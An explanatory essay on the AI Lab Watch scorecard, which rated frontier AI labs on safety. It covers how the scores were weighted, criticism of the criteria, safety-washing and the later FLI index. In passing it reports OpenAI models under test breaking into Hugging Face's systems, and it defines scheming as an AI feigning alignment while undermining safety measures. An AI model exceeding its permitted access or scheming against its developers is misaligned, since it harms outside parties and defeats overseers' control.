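# AI Lab Watch: ranking frontier AI labs on safety, and whether first place misleads

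## What AI Lab Watch is and what the dispute is about

AI Lab Watch is a public scorecard that uses one list of criteria to rate AI companies on what they do to prevent extreme risks, including human extinction. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI governance, ran it from April 2024 to September 2025. Most of the companies on it are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

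Anthropic came first in the final version of AI Lab Watch, with a score of 28%. The dispute is about how to read that result. By its measure, Anthropic did more than its rivals but earned little more than a quarter of the available points. One objection to rankings of this kind is that people repeat who came first and leave out the low score, so a critical table ends up as publicity for the top lab.

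### The scorecard and the person behind it

Stein-Perlman writes on the site's front page that he worries future powerful AIs will cause an existential catastrophe. So he collected actions that AI companies could take to improve safety, along with the public information he could find on what the companies were doing.

Stein-Perlman had been writing about AI labs for a while before AI Lab Watch. In April 2023 he posted a reading list of ideas for AI labs on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. That July he posted a collection of the labs' statements on governance, and later in the year he wrote about their new safety frameworks. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP.

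Those documents are a large part of why a scorecard seemed worth building. A lab writes its own framework, runs most of its own tests and chooses what to publish about both, so an outsider who wants to compare labs has to read a lot of corporate prose closely. For example, a commenter on the launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, complained that the scores gave OpenAI no credit for its "huge commitment" of 20% of its computing power to a safety team. Stein-Perlman (2024) replied that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years. Because the labs' use of computing power was growing exponentially, he thought that might be quite little by 2027. He added that a real 20% would be great, and that even 5% would be nice.

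The site went live on 30 April 2024. Stein-Perlman described it as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people". A friend, Michael Keenan, did most of the web development. Stein-Perlman asked readers for better criteria and for help finding an institution to house the project.

He also admitted that he did not quite know what the site was for. When a commenter asked how it was supposed to do any good, he replied that the original goal had involved public attention, that he had realised some weeks earlier he was not on track to get it, and that he had launched largely to find out whether to continue. He thought a scorecard built for attention would instead have a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts scoring by a set process, and criteria that more people could agree on, with less focus on human extinction. He expected someone else to build that soon. People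 now argue about the table's reputational effects, even though he had more or less given up on reaching the public with it.

He also kept criticising labs in posts, including the labs that scored well. Within a month of the launch, he had written that DeepMind's safety framework was weak and unambitious, that AI companies weren't really using external evaluators, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to choose part of its board, might be powerless.

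On 26 May 2025 Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard with a new one. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he had redone the content from scratch, and thanked Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, for designing the site. He also wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the website then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information, and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing that information. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone defended the numbers more narrowly, as a way to help readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose, usually the places where labs differ most or where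 scores are especially high or low.

So the people who made the table saw the percentages partly as a way to direct readers to the text underneath. A reader who takes away only the order of the labs is using the table in nearly the opposite way.

### What became of it

According to a notice on the front page, Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025 and might return to it or hand it to someone else. There is no public sign that either has happened. The *AI Lab Watch* entry in Reletter, a newsletter directory, recorded 20 issues of the site's newsletter as of June 2026, the last from September 2025. It also mentions a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, where he examined companies' claims about the safety of particular models, mostly for readers who work on AI safety professionally.

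Stein-Perlman's own work has moved to philanthropy. By the end of 2025 his forum profile described him as researching donation opportunities, and he was posting about how political donations can hurt a career and about end-of-year taxes. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, March 2026) advises a new grantmaker that most of the value lies in finding or creating projects many times better than the funding bar, and little in sorting those near it. ("LARPing", or live-action role-play, is self-mocking here.) As of September 2026, his LessWrong profile described his work as prioritisation research for longtermist philanthropy, which puts great weight on the far future, and listed the scorecard under "previously". He still follows the labs, and his 2026 comments include links to the reports on a July incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into the systems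 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The scores don't reflect that incident or anything else after September 2025. Anyone who quotes the ranking in late 2026 is quoting a judgment more than a year old, which is a long time in this industry.

### Rankings, standards and curves

Much of the argument about AI Lab Watch comes from confusing a few ideas that are easy to tell apart in an everyday case. Suppose an inspector visits all seven restaurants on a street.

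A **relative ranking** orders labs by how they compare with each other, like a list of restaurants from the cleanest kitchen to the dirtiest. Such a list helps a diner choose among the restaurants, but it doesn't establish whether any of them is clean enough to eat at.

An **absolute standard** is a level of practice that is adequate for the risk, regardless of what others do. For example, a kitchen must keep its meat cold and have no mice, or it has to close.

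**Grading on a curve** means judging each kitchen by its rank among the others, so the cleanest one gets an A even if it has mice.

**Safety-washing** is making something look safer than it is. For example, a restaurant safety-washes when it displays a hygiene policy in its window but its cooks ignore the policy.

For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman listed actions, gave them weights, and awarded each lab points for what public information showed it doing. No lab's points depended on another's, so every score could have risen if all the labs had improved, and all could have been zero if none had done anything.

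The security category is an example. It assesses how well labs are preparing to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Stein-Perlman had in mind attacks by the world's most capable cyber institutions, with the theft as a top priority. No lab scored above 5% against this very high standard, though the leader would have received a top grade on a curve.

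The percentages don't measure labs against an absolute standard, and the checklist has no pass mark. Under the 2025 post, a reader named Anders Lindström called it silly to give a score based on guesswork. When others disagreed, he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered. A lab with 100% would have earned every point on the list, but that would not certify that it was safe. Stein-Perlman warned on the front page that the criteria were not exhaustive, that some important variables were hard to measure, and that the weights and many of the scores were largely judgment calls. Nor does Anthropic's 28% mean that it had gone 28% of the way to safety, since nobody knows how the points convert into risk. The score is still informative, because it shows that the top-ranked lab missed most of the points on a list drawn up by one careful observer.

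The result gets graded on a curve afterwards, when people repeat the ranking without the score. "Anthropic scored 28%, more than any other lab" becomes "Anthropic ranks first on safety", and that becomes "Anthropic is the safe one". The first change removes the only information about how well Anthropic did in absolute terms, and the second adds an absolute claim that nobody measured. This can happen without anyone lying, because a ranking is easier to remember than a percentage that takes a paragraph to explain.

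Readers treated the scores as a ranking from the start. One commenter on the launch post summarised the site as rating OpenAI and Anthropic the "least-bad options". The commenter worried that, whatever the two companies' activities looked like, their incentives were very poor for safety compared with those of an AI lab inside a large technology company that has other sources of revenue.

Stein-Perlman's own writing shows that one sentence can both compare companies and make clear that being ahead doesn't amount to much. In his last post for the project, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, Stein-Perlman (2025) judged Anthropic's policy recommendations "better for safety than other companies', despite not including real regulation". He also wrote that all the American frontier companies oppose strong regulation "to varying degrees".

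### Where "safety-washing" comes from

The word "safetywashing" copies "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined to describe hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet while the hotel saves on laundry. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a LessWrong post, proposed the AI version. It opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that Chevron spends little on but advertises heavily, though Scholl cautioned that his source was a book hostile to the company. His AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl didn't invent the word, as a commenter under his post remembered hearing it often among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

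Scholl guessed that the towel cards do a little good on balance, and that some hotels put them up sincerely. A practice can do good and still leave people with a false overall impression. Similarly, evidence that a lab's safety research is useful would not by itself settle whether the lab deserves its reputation for safety.

*Beware safety-washing*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term more fully as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when it isn't. Its examples include a company that picks whichever approach to safety is most convenient for it, and one that features its safety team in the media while giving the team little power. The harms it lists are that outsiders relax when they shouldn't, companies lose a reason to improve, and some people go to work for harmful companies because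 they don't know about the harm.

A commenter there raised a problem that also applies to AI Lab Watch. Anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so accusations of "safety-washing" could be used to attack people who favour a different approach. The post's author agreed that this was a danger but doubted that the right approach to climate or humane farming is as settled as the commenter implied. Anyone who accuses a company of safety-washing therefore has to say what it looks safer than, and publishing a fixed list of criteria is one way to do that. But AI Lab Watch's criteria are Stein-Perlman's own, and someone who rejects his view of the risks has little reason to accept his scores.

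The word also has a technical use, which concerns test results. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure something distinct from how capable a model is. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the model's position along the first principal component, the direction in which the models' results vary most. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

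The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that researchers had used to measure alignment with human preferences, compared with an average of 67.5% among the capability tests themselves. A lab could therefore train a bigger model, see its "alignment" score rise, and present progress on capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

AI Lab Watch mostly avoids this problem because it scored labs on what they do, not on how their models perform on benchmarks. The dispute over its ranking concerns Scholl's broader meaning. In his examples a company improves its own image, whereas here the flattering result comes from an outsider who thought the company's efforts fell far short. If the result improves the company's image, it does so when other people repeat it.

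The first question is whether calling a lab the best on safety misleads people into believing that its safety is good enough. The second is whether first place should guide someone deciding where to work, either in a targeted safety role (a job whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, such as alignment research or securing model weights) or in one of the many other jobs that make a lab's models more capable.

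## How the scores were computed and what they leave out

Anthropic's 28% is a weighted average of seven category scores, each of which combines judgments about particular practices. Anthropic's first place would mean little if slightly different weights or judgments would have put DeepMind on top.

### From a public fact to a percentage

Each of Stein-Perlman's criteria is an action he wanted AI companies to take. Scoring even one can require a lot of judgment, as in an exchange under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. One criterion in the 2024 version was whether a lab gives outside parties access to its models to test for dangerous capabilities. A reader cited an article saying that only DeepMind had given the British government's AI safety institute access to a model before release, and suggested tracking this. Stein-Perlman replied that DeepMind shouldn't get too much credit because it seemed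 to have shared only a version with its safety training and filters in place. Testers with that access can learn how the product behaves, but not much about what the model could do for someone who got around the filters.

He then grouped the criteria into categories and weighted both. According to the front page of AI Lab Watch (2025), the weights reflect both how important something currently is for safety and how much signal the criteria capture. Because one percentage covers both, a low weight is ambiguous. Planning has the lowest, 6%, which could mean that plans matter little at the moment or that a published plan is poor evidence of what a company will do. The second reading seems likelier, since Stein-Perlman has written that companies probably won't follow their current safety policies.

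The table below gives the weights and the top three companies' scores as of 13 July 2025. "Scheming" means an AI pretending to be aligned while working against its developers' safety measures.

| Category | What earns points | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Testing models for dangerous capabilities; preparing to check whether they will behave well when the stakes are high | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
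| Scheming risk prevention | Preparing for models that scheme, especially when the company uses them internally | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | Doing and publishing research on extreme risks; giving outside researchers model access and mentoring | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | Preparing to stop customers from using models to cause a catastrophe | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
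| Extreme security | Preparing to protect model weights and code from the most capable attackers | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | Telling others about incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | Planning for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon, and for safety turning out to be hard | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

In the final version, dated 15 September 2025, Anthropic had 28%, DeepMind 20%, OpenAI 18%, Meta 5%, xAI 4%, Microsoft 3% and DeepSeek 1%. Anthropic's category scores by then were 44, 4, 70, 14, 3, 35 and 14, in the order of the table. Multiplying each by its weight gives:

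11.9 + 0.8 + 9.8 + 1.7 + 0.4 + 2.8 + 0.8 = 28.2

Anthropic, which ranked first, earned 21.7 of its 28.2 points for risk assessment and safety research. A third of the weight goes to scheming and extreme security, which cover whether a lab is ready to contain a scheming model and to keep a spy agency from stealing a model. Anthropic earned 1.2 of a possible 33 points for these two categories.

Anthropic's score had been much higher in 2024, but Stein-Perlman rewrote the criteria in between, so the drop doesn't mean the company got worse. He first gave Anthropic 45. Soon after the launch he published *Questions for labs* (2024), a list of things he couldn't find out from public sources. He had sent the questions to several labs a week earlier and got almost nothing back. Then Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic sent corrections and clarified a couple of the company's policies, and Stein-Perlman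 raised the score to 48. No other lab had sent him anything substantive.

Those three points came from better information about Anthropic. A company with the same practices whose staff said less would have scored lower. This is defensible, because labs ought to be open, but it means every category partly measures how much a company says in public.

### Changing the weights

Stein-Perlman says the weights are largely judgment calls, so the obvious test of the ranking is to change them. A reader of the 2024 version asked for a way to do this, and Stein-Perlman said he would make a spreadsheet. The results below are calculations from the published category scores and don't appear on the site.

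If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get about 26% on the September scores, DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 16%, which is close to the published result. Dropping any one category doesn't change the leader either. Risk assessment contributes the most to Anthropic's lead over DeepMind, but without it Anthropic would still be ahead on the July scores, by about 21% to 18%.

DeepMind comes first only if more weight goes to the three categories where it beats Anthropic (scheming, extreme security and planning). On those alone, DeepMind scores about 10% and Anthropic about 5%. The three categories make up 39% of the total weight, and they would have to make up about 77% for DeepMind to come first overall (73% on the July scores). Someone who thought that scheming models and stolen weights were nearly the whole problem could choose that weighting, and DeepMind would then lead with a score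 of about 14%.

Second place is less secure. On the July scores, OpenAI would pass DeepMind if the weight for sharing risk information rose from 8% to about 23%.

So the weights matter less than one might fear, at least for first place. The choice of criteria could matter more, and changing the weights can't test that. When researchers scored companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House, OpenAI came first, with 83%. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which also has its own criteria, puts Anthropic first.

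### Hendrycks's objections

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, wrote the most detailed criticism of the criteria. He was writing about the 2024 version, and some of what he criticized has since been removed, but several of his points still apply.

He thought that the scorecard was fixated on rogue AI and should have been openly described that way, rather than as a general tracker of extreme risks. In his view, the risk-assessment criteria gave too little priority to biological weapons, and a lab could get twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AIs on tasks that people can't easily check) as for red-teaming (attacking its own model to find flaws). He added that labs seemed to earn points in three separate categories for the same kind of alignment work.

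The 2025 version still leans this way, with 21% of the weight on scheming and 12% on misuse. But Hendrycks's complaint is not a reason to rank Anthropic lower. Moving all of the scheming weight to misuse would raise Anthropic's July total from 27% to about 29%, and leave DeepMind at 20% and OpenAI at 18%.

Hendrycks also objected to how many points companies could earn for voluntary commitments, which they can easily break. This is a fair worry about any scorecard that relies on published policies, but it seems inconsistent with his complaint, made at about the same time, that OpenAI deserved credit for promising computing power to its safety team. He had a reason to take that promise seriously. He wrote under *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that he had heard OpenAI employees outside the team grumble that it had too much computing power, and that people on the team treated the computing power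 as a real strategic asset. Stein-Perlman allowed that Hendrycks might have private information, but said the public wording committed OpenAI to very little. Within weeks OpenAI had disbanded the team, and a reader was asking whether the company's score for its alignment programme should now be zero.

Both men had a point. A method that counts only public evidence can miss work inside a company, but it also keeps the scorer from giving credit for practices that he can't check and that the company can end at any time.

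Security raised the same difficulty. Hendrycks said the 2024 scores seemed to be in the wrong order, because large technology companies have spent many years protecting valuable systems and start-ups like Anthropic and OpenAI haven't. He said Google uses physical security keys for logging in, which other companies don't do reliably. Stein-Perlman also had the impression that Google's security was better, but he didn't know how to score it objectively from public information and asked for suggestions. Hendrycks replied that it was unclear what a good checklist would look like.

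By 2025 Google DeepMind led on security, though with only 5%. Microsoft, which runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, got 0%. A company like that can score this low because the category covers preparation for attacks by the most capable states, not the ordinary quality of a company's defences. Stein-Perlman had no way to establish whether Microsoft is easier to steal from than Anthropic, so the 0% doesn't show that it is.

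Hendrycks complained that the internal governance criteria suited start-ups with unusual legal structures. He argued that older companies have layers of process that stop one leader from acting alone, and the criteria gave no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. The 2025 table has no governance category, which removes the questionable scores but also leaves out who inside a company can stop a dangerous project.

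Hendrycks's last major objection was that companies got no points for how they behave when legislators propose rules. The Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and Hendrycks had seen some companies fight it much harder than others. He thought this might separate good companies from bad ones better than most of the listed criteria. Stein-Perlman answered that if somebody produced a good account of the labs' policy advocacy, he would link to it and maybe defer to it. He wrote one himself in the last month of the project, but none of the seven categories covers the subject. Including it would probably not have changed the ranking, because he judged Anthropic's policy recommendations better than its competitors'. It might well have lowered everyone's score, because he also thought that all the American frontier companies opposed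 strong regulation.

Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful but said he disagreed with some of the facts. Another reader, building on Hendrycks's comments, objected that the criteria required particular countermeasures even where a lab might have a good reason to do something else. For example, a lab could lose points for releasing a model's weights even after a careful assessment had found the release safe. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw but said that capturing every nuance would make the scorecard harder to read.

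### The words behind the numbers

On the front page of AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". Under the 2025 relaunch post, where he defended keeping the numbers, one reader said it was great to be able to click from each block to the details, once he had worked out how. Another reader, Caleb Biddulph, said he had always thought Stein-Perlman and Zac Hatfield-Dodds were the same person. He had therefore believed that an Anthropic employee produced a ranking with Anthropic near the top, and learning otherwise cleared up some of his confusion.

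In *Asks for Anthropic* (2024), Stein-Perlman called Anthropic the best frontier lab on safety but listed well over a dozen things it should do better. He chose Anthropic because it was the most likely to listen, and said a list for any other lab would include most of the same items "plus lots more". He wanted Anthropic to let independent auditors examine its models before release, publish its private security reports, stop advocating against good policy, and avoid giving people an exaggerated idea of its research into how models work internally. Many of the items include the phrase "like all labs". He also complained that Anthropic had promised more than a year earlier to pay outsiders for finding flaws in its models but was the only frontier lab without such a programme, an item he later marked as done.

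Hatfield-Dodds replied that many of the requests were impossible to carry out. He wrote that AI safety had no established auditors or audit standards yet, and that Anthropic had usually considered doing more and concluded that it already had the best available trade-off. Other readers objected that they kept hearing answers like this, in which Anthropic's conduct would look better if they knew what went on inside the company. That may be true, but only people with inside access could check it.

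The Long-Term Benefit Trust bothered Stein-Perlman for the same reason. In *Questions for labs* he wrote that, at least among his friends, Anthropic got far more credit for the Trust than public information justified. Outsiders couldn't rule out that Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's big investors, could abolish it at will. He thought it was "not cool" to claim credit for the Trust while withholding the details, and he asked Anthropic to publish the agreement.

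Stein-Perlman was also surprised in 2024 that Anthropic had no apparent commitment to publish its safety research, although its leaders had said on podcasts that it did publish it. The company had a huge safety team and had put out about five papers that year. He thought this was consistent with a company that put winning the race ahead of helping other labs with safety. One commenter suggested instead that Anthropic had too few people with the context to decide what was safe to release. Yet by 2025 safety research was Anthropic's best category, at 68% and then 70%, the highest score any lab got in any category. Its record may have improved since his criticism, and the category also covers help for outside researchers.

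The same goes for **risk assessment**, the category with the most weight. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), published about a month before the July table, Stein-Perlman reviewed OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic's reports on their tests for dangerous capabilities. He found that the companies usually reported seemingly strong test results, then said the model was safe without explaining why. For example, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern for bioweapons but didn't say how it had decided this, and Stein-Perlman called two of its thresholds absurd. On hacking, Anthropic named two sets of tests as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. It gave the stronger Claude Opus 4's results for one set, but for the other, three simulated networks, it said only that Opus 4 generally did better than an older model, which had already passed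 two of the three.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated their models by testing them badly. On one set of AI research tasks, a model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, though it had earlier scored 0.51 in tests by METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic cautioned that the two figures weren't directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman assumed this was because Anthropic's testing was worse. Scores also depend heavily on the number of attempts a model gets. On DeepMind's one test of AI research ability, its model scored about 0.15 with a single attempt at each task, and about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated the score for several attempts. Anthropic had planned to allow ten attempts but then allowed one. It still led this category by 12 points, with 44%.

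Stein-Perlman criticised the companies most harshly on security. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-level scale for how well a company protects its model weights, from level 1, which keeps out amateurs, to level 5, which can withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. In *AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights* (2025), he wrote that the companies' published policies for powerful AI reach only level 3 or 4, which he called "very inadequate". He reasoned that if a rival can steal an AI that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't slow down for safety without losing the race.

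Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights from states. Stein-Perlman gave it little credit for this because it hadn't specified how, and he didn't think it was on track to do so. He also found a gap in its existing security standard, which didn't cover threats from insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. This exception probably applies to many people, and an attacker who can hack one of them becomes an insider. Anthropic added the exception just before the standard took effect, and Stein-Perlman presumed the company couldn't meet the earlier version.

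However, he didn't think a company should build level 5 security by itself, because it would be very expensive and slow, and a less careful competitor would pull ahead. He wanted companies to prepare so that they could implement it quickly, to admit how far they were from what the risk required, and to call for everyone to improve together. A score of 3% therefore reflects both Anthropic's own choices and a problem that no lab can solve alone, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

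Stein-Perlman's written assessments are sometimes more favorable than the scores. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of how they stop customers from using their models to make bioweapons, with decent evidence that it works. A month later, Anthropic's score for misuse prevention was 14%. He also thought that misuse by customers was a much easier problem than securing weights against states or dealing with misaligned models, and that the companies were much less on track on those two. He added that companies outside the top three were "doing basically nothing on safety".

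Stein-Perlman called every company's plans for securing powerful AI inadequate and faulted all of them on other particular practices, but in these posts he didn't say that every lab is inadequate overall or that no responsible person could run one. He wrote that a responsible developer shouldn't pause on its own, but should talk openly about the "crazy situation" it is in, the risks as it sees them, and what it would do if things turned out differently. He thought no lab had done so.

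## Whether praising the best lab launders its reputation

In *Asks for Anthropic*, Stein-Perlman called Anthropic the best frontier lab on safety and then listed its faults at length. Critics of this kind of praise worry that other people will repeat the first part and forget the rest. Their argument has four steps:

1. A lab comes first in a comparison of safety practices.
2. People repeat the rank but not the low score behind it.
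3. The lab gets more trust than its practices deserve.
4. Trust brings it talented staff, money and lenient treatment from politicians, which help it build more powerful AI.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic comes first in more than one comparison, and there are signs that investors and staff relied on what they took to be its safety promises. But there is little evidence that a ranking created that trust, and even less that it has made politicians lenient.

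The argument also applies without a ranking. One forum commenter, writing to people who steer job candidates towards OpenAI and Anthropic, called the problem "align-washing". The commenter asked how the labs would use their alignment work to look safety-conscious, and so avoid stricter rules and attract more idealistic engineers.

### Critics of the scorecard and critics of Anthropic

Few critics make this argument about AI Lab Watch itself. Hendrycks thought it was "a little too quirky" to put social pressure on labs. The closest thing to a laundering charge came from a commenter who suspected that people liked the project partly because it didn't threaten the labs. The commenter thought Anthropic had especially little to fear, since it was winning and was already the favourite of senior people in AI safety. If so, the favouritism came before the scorecard and needs another explanation.

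Most of the criticism concerns praise for Anthropic in general, or the habit of comparing labs. In 2023 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reviewed the safety policies that companies had published for a British government summit. He said that "some get a much higher F grade than others", but he gave them all an F, which would be hard for even the top-ranked company to use as publicity.

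A reader discussing Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy went further and called comparing labs mostly a distraction. The reader agreed that Anthropic's policy was more concrete than OpenAI's, which OpenAI hadn't yet published. But the policy required Anthropic to define a more dangerous class of models and explain how it planned to align them before moving to that class, and it set no standard for how good the plan had to be. The reader thought a concrete commitment would be to solve a particular open problem in alignment and have someone verify the solution. The reader also feared that governments would copy the policy and let companies keep building bigger models until an auditor could prove danger, whereas companies in other high-risk industries have to show that they are safe.

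Someone replied that the policy was meant as a conditional pause, so a company that got its protections ready in time wouldn't have to stop. They agreed that the burden of proof should probably fall on the company, but warned that the evidence of safety might come only from building the larger models. A prediction market at the time gave Anthropic a 35% chance of pausing for at least a month because of its security commitments.

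The distraction argument is about where effort should go, and the reader wanted more talented people working on government action. The argument is weaker against AI Lab Watch because its criteria described what labs should do, whether or not any lab was doing it.

A later LessWrong discussion quantified the worry about false security. Someone asked readers to rate each lab's influence on the future per dollar it spends. One commenter guessed that if an average AI company is at −100, Anthropic is at −75. The commenter thought most companies care roughly 10% as much about safety as they should, and Anthropic roughly 15%. They thought Anthropic still does harm by adding to the competition, but that a superintelligent AI under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone.

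The same commenter also saw a significant chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic would turn out to be the worst company of all, because its greater but still insufficient attention to safety might reassure people so much that good regulations never pass. The −75 is a median guess, so it doesn't reflect how bad that outcome would be. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 40% and that Anthropic is at −75 otherwise. If the bad outcome is worse than about −138, the average falls below −100, and Anthropic looks worse than an ordinary AI company.

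Nobody has measured any of this. Another commenter thought Anthropic did more damage than OpenAI because it got people who care about existential risk to "sell out", but admitted to being uncertain by orders of magnitude. The example does show how someone can consider Anthropic's practices the best in the industry and still fear that it is the most harmful lab.

### Samin's case against trusting Anthropic

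Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI risk, argued at length in November 2025 that Anthropic is untrustworthy. He said its leaders had given assurances and later dropped them without saying so. According to Samin, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former FTX executive Nishad Singh, both early investors, believed Anthropic had committed not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Moskovitz got this impression from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did push the frontier. Some employees said Anthropic had never made an explicit commitment.

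Samin also accused Anthropic of working to weaken safety laws, including SB 1047, while presenting itself as a supporter of oversight. He asked people considering non-safety jobs there to think about whether the company deserved their trust.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, objected that "untrustworthy" meant little unless Samin said whether he was comparing Anthropic with other AI labs, companies in general or some other standard. Ngo also thought Samin made it hard to separate evidence from inference. He said, for example, that a claim that Anthropic is as focused on commercial success as OpenAI would need evidence about headcount, computing power or executives' time. He thought Samin gave too little weight to the possibility that leaders had honestly changed their minds, and he advised readers to treat the post as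 a collection of links and mostly ignore the story connecting them.

Samin replied that a simple verdict on a complicated organisation can be accurate, and asked to be shown specific errors. Another reader thought intentions did not matter, because Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them.

Ngo was asking for something like a scorecard that applies one standard to several companies. His objection is a good reason to distrust the general verdict, but it doesn't change what the investors believed. If they invested partly because of that belief, Anthropic's reputation for caution helped it raise money. But they formed the belief before AI Lab Watch existed, so the scorecard didn't influence it.

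### What a comparison might improve

The main defence of AI Lab Watch came from a commenter in its launch thread who had discussed the project with Stein-Perlman. People worried about AI risk are often accused of supporting Anthropic out of social loyalty. The commenter thought the accusation had some merit, because many of them couldn't explain in any depth how Anthropic differed from OpenAI. A table of concrete practices would let them learn the differences and help them decide which lab to press and about what.

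This seems right for anyone who reads the table. An admirer of Anthropic who looks up its score for extreme security finds 3%, and has a specific weakness to criticize. The table is less useful to someone who only hears which lab came first. The thread also included a warning that a lab can "score in 1st place and still produce a catastrophe". On that reading, the scorecard leaves open whether anyone should be building such powerful AI now.

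AI Lab Watch provides little support for another claim by defenders of rankings, that ranking labs makes them compete on safety. *Questions for labs* drew corrections from an Anthropic employee, which raised the company's score without changing its practices. A larger and more recent index is a better test of this claim.

### First place with a C+

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, each working in the areas that matched their expertise, graded nine companies against absolute standards. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the area grades.

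| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

The numbers are grade points, with 4.0 for an A. Anthropic came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

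Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the total, so the C+ is too high for a reader whose main concern is human extinction. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, and six of the nine got an F. Reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy", and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

At least one prominent news report, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), gave Anthropic's rank and its C+ in the same sentence. One article doesn't show what people say to each other or what a recruiter tells a candidate. But people may be less likely to leave out a letter grade than AI Lab Watch's 28%, because most already know that a C+ isn't very good.

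The reviewers themselves raised the issue of safety-washing. They thought companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly, which exposes the companies to the criticism that they are "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Anthropic got the best grade for current harms even though the reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

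The index and AI Lab Watch are not independent evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch's record of the companies' safety research, with newer work added, as part of its evidence on existential safety. Axios noted that several members of the index's panel are well known for their concern about advanced AI. Such a panel might mark every company down, which would distort the grades more than the ranking. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights.

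The index gives the competition argument some support. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in its survey at first, whereas five of the nine answered this time. He said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". However, answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its record just by responding. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe may have mattered more than the grades.

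The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still kept first place and got the highest grade for its framework. A ranking can't show a decline if the competitors decline too, and in this case even Anthropic's overall grade was unchanged from the winter, at C+.

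### The promise to pause

Anthropic retreated on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its RSP. In earlier versions, the company had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if those protections were inadequate. Version 3.0 removed that language.

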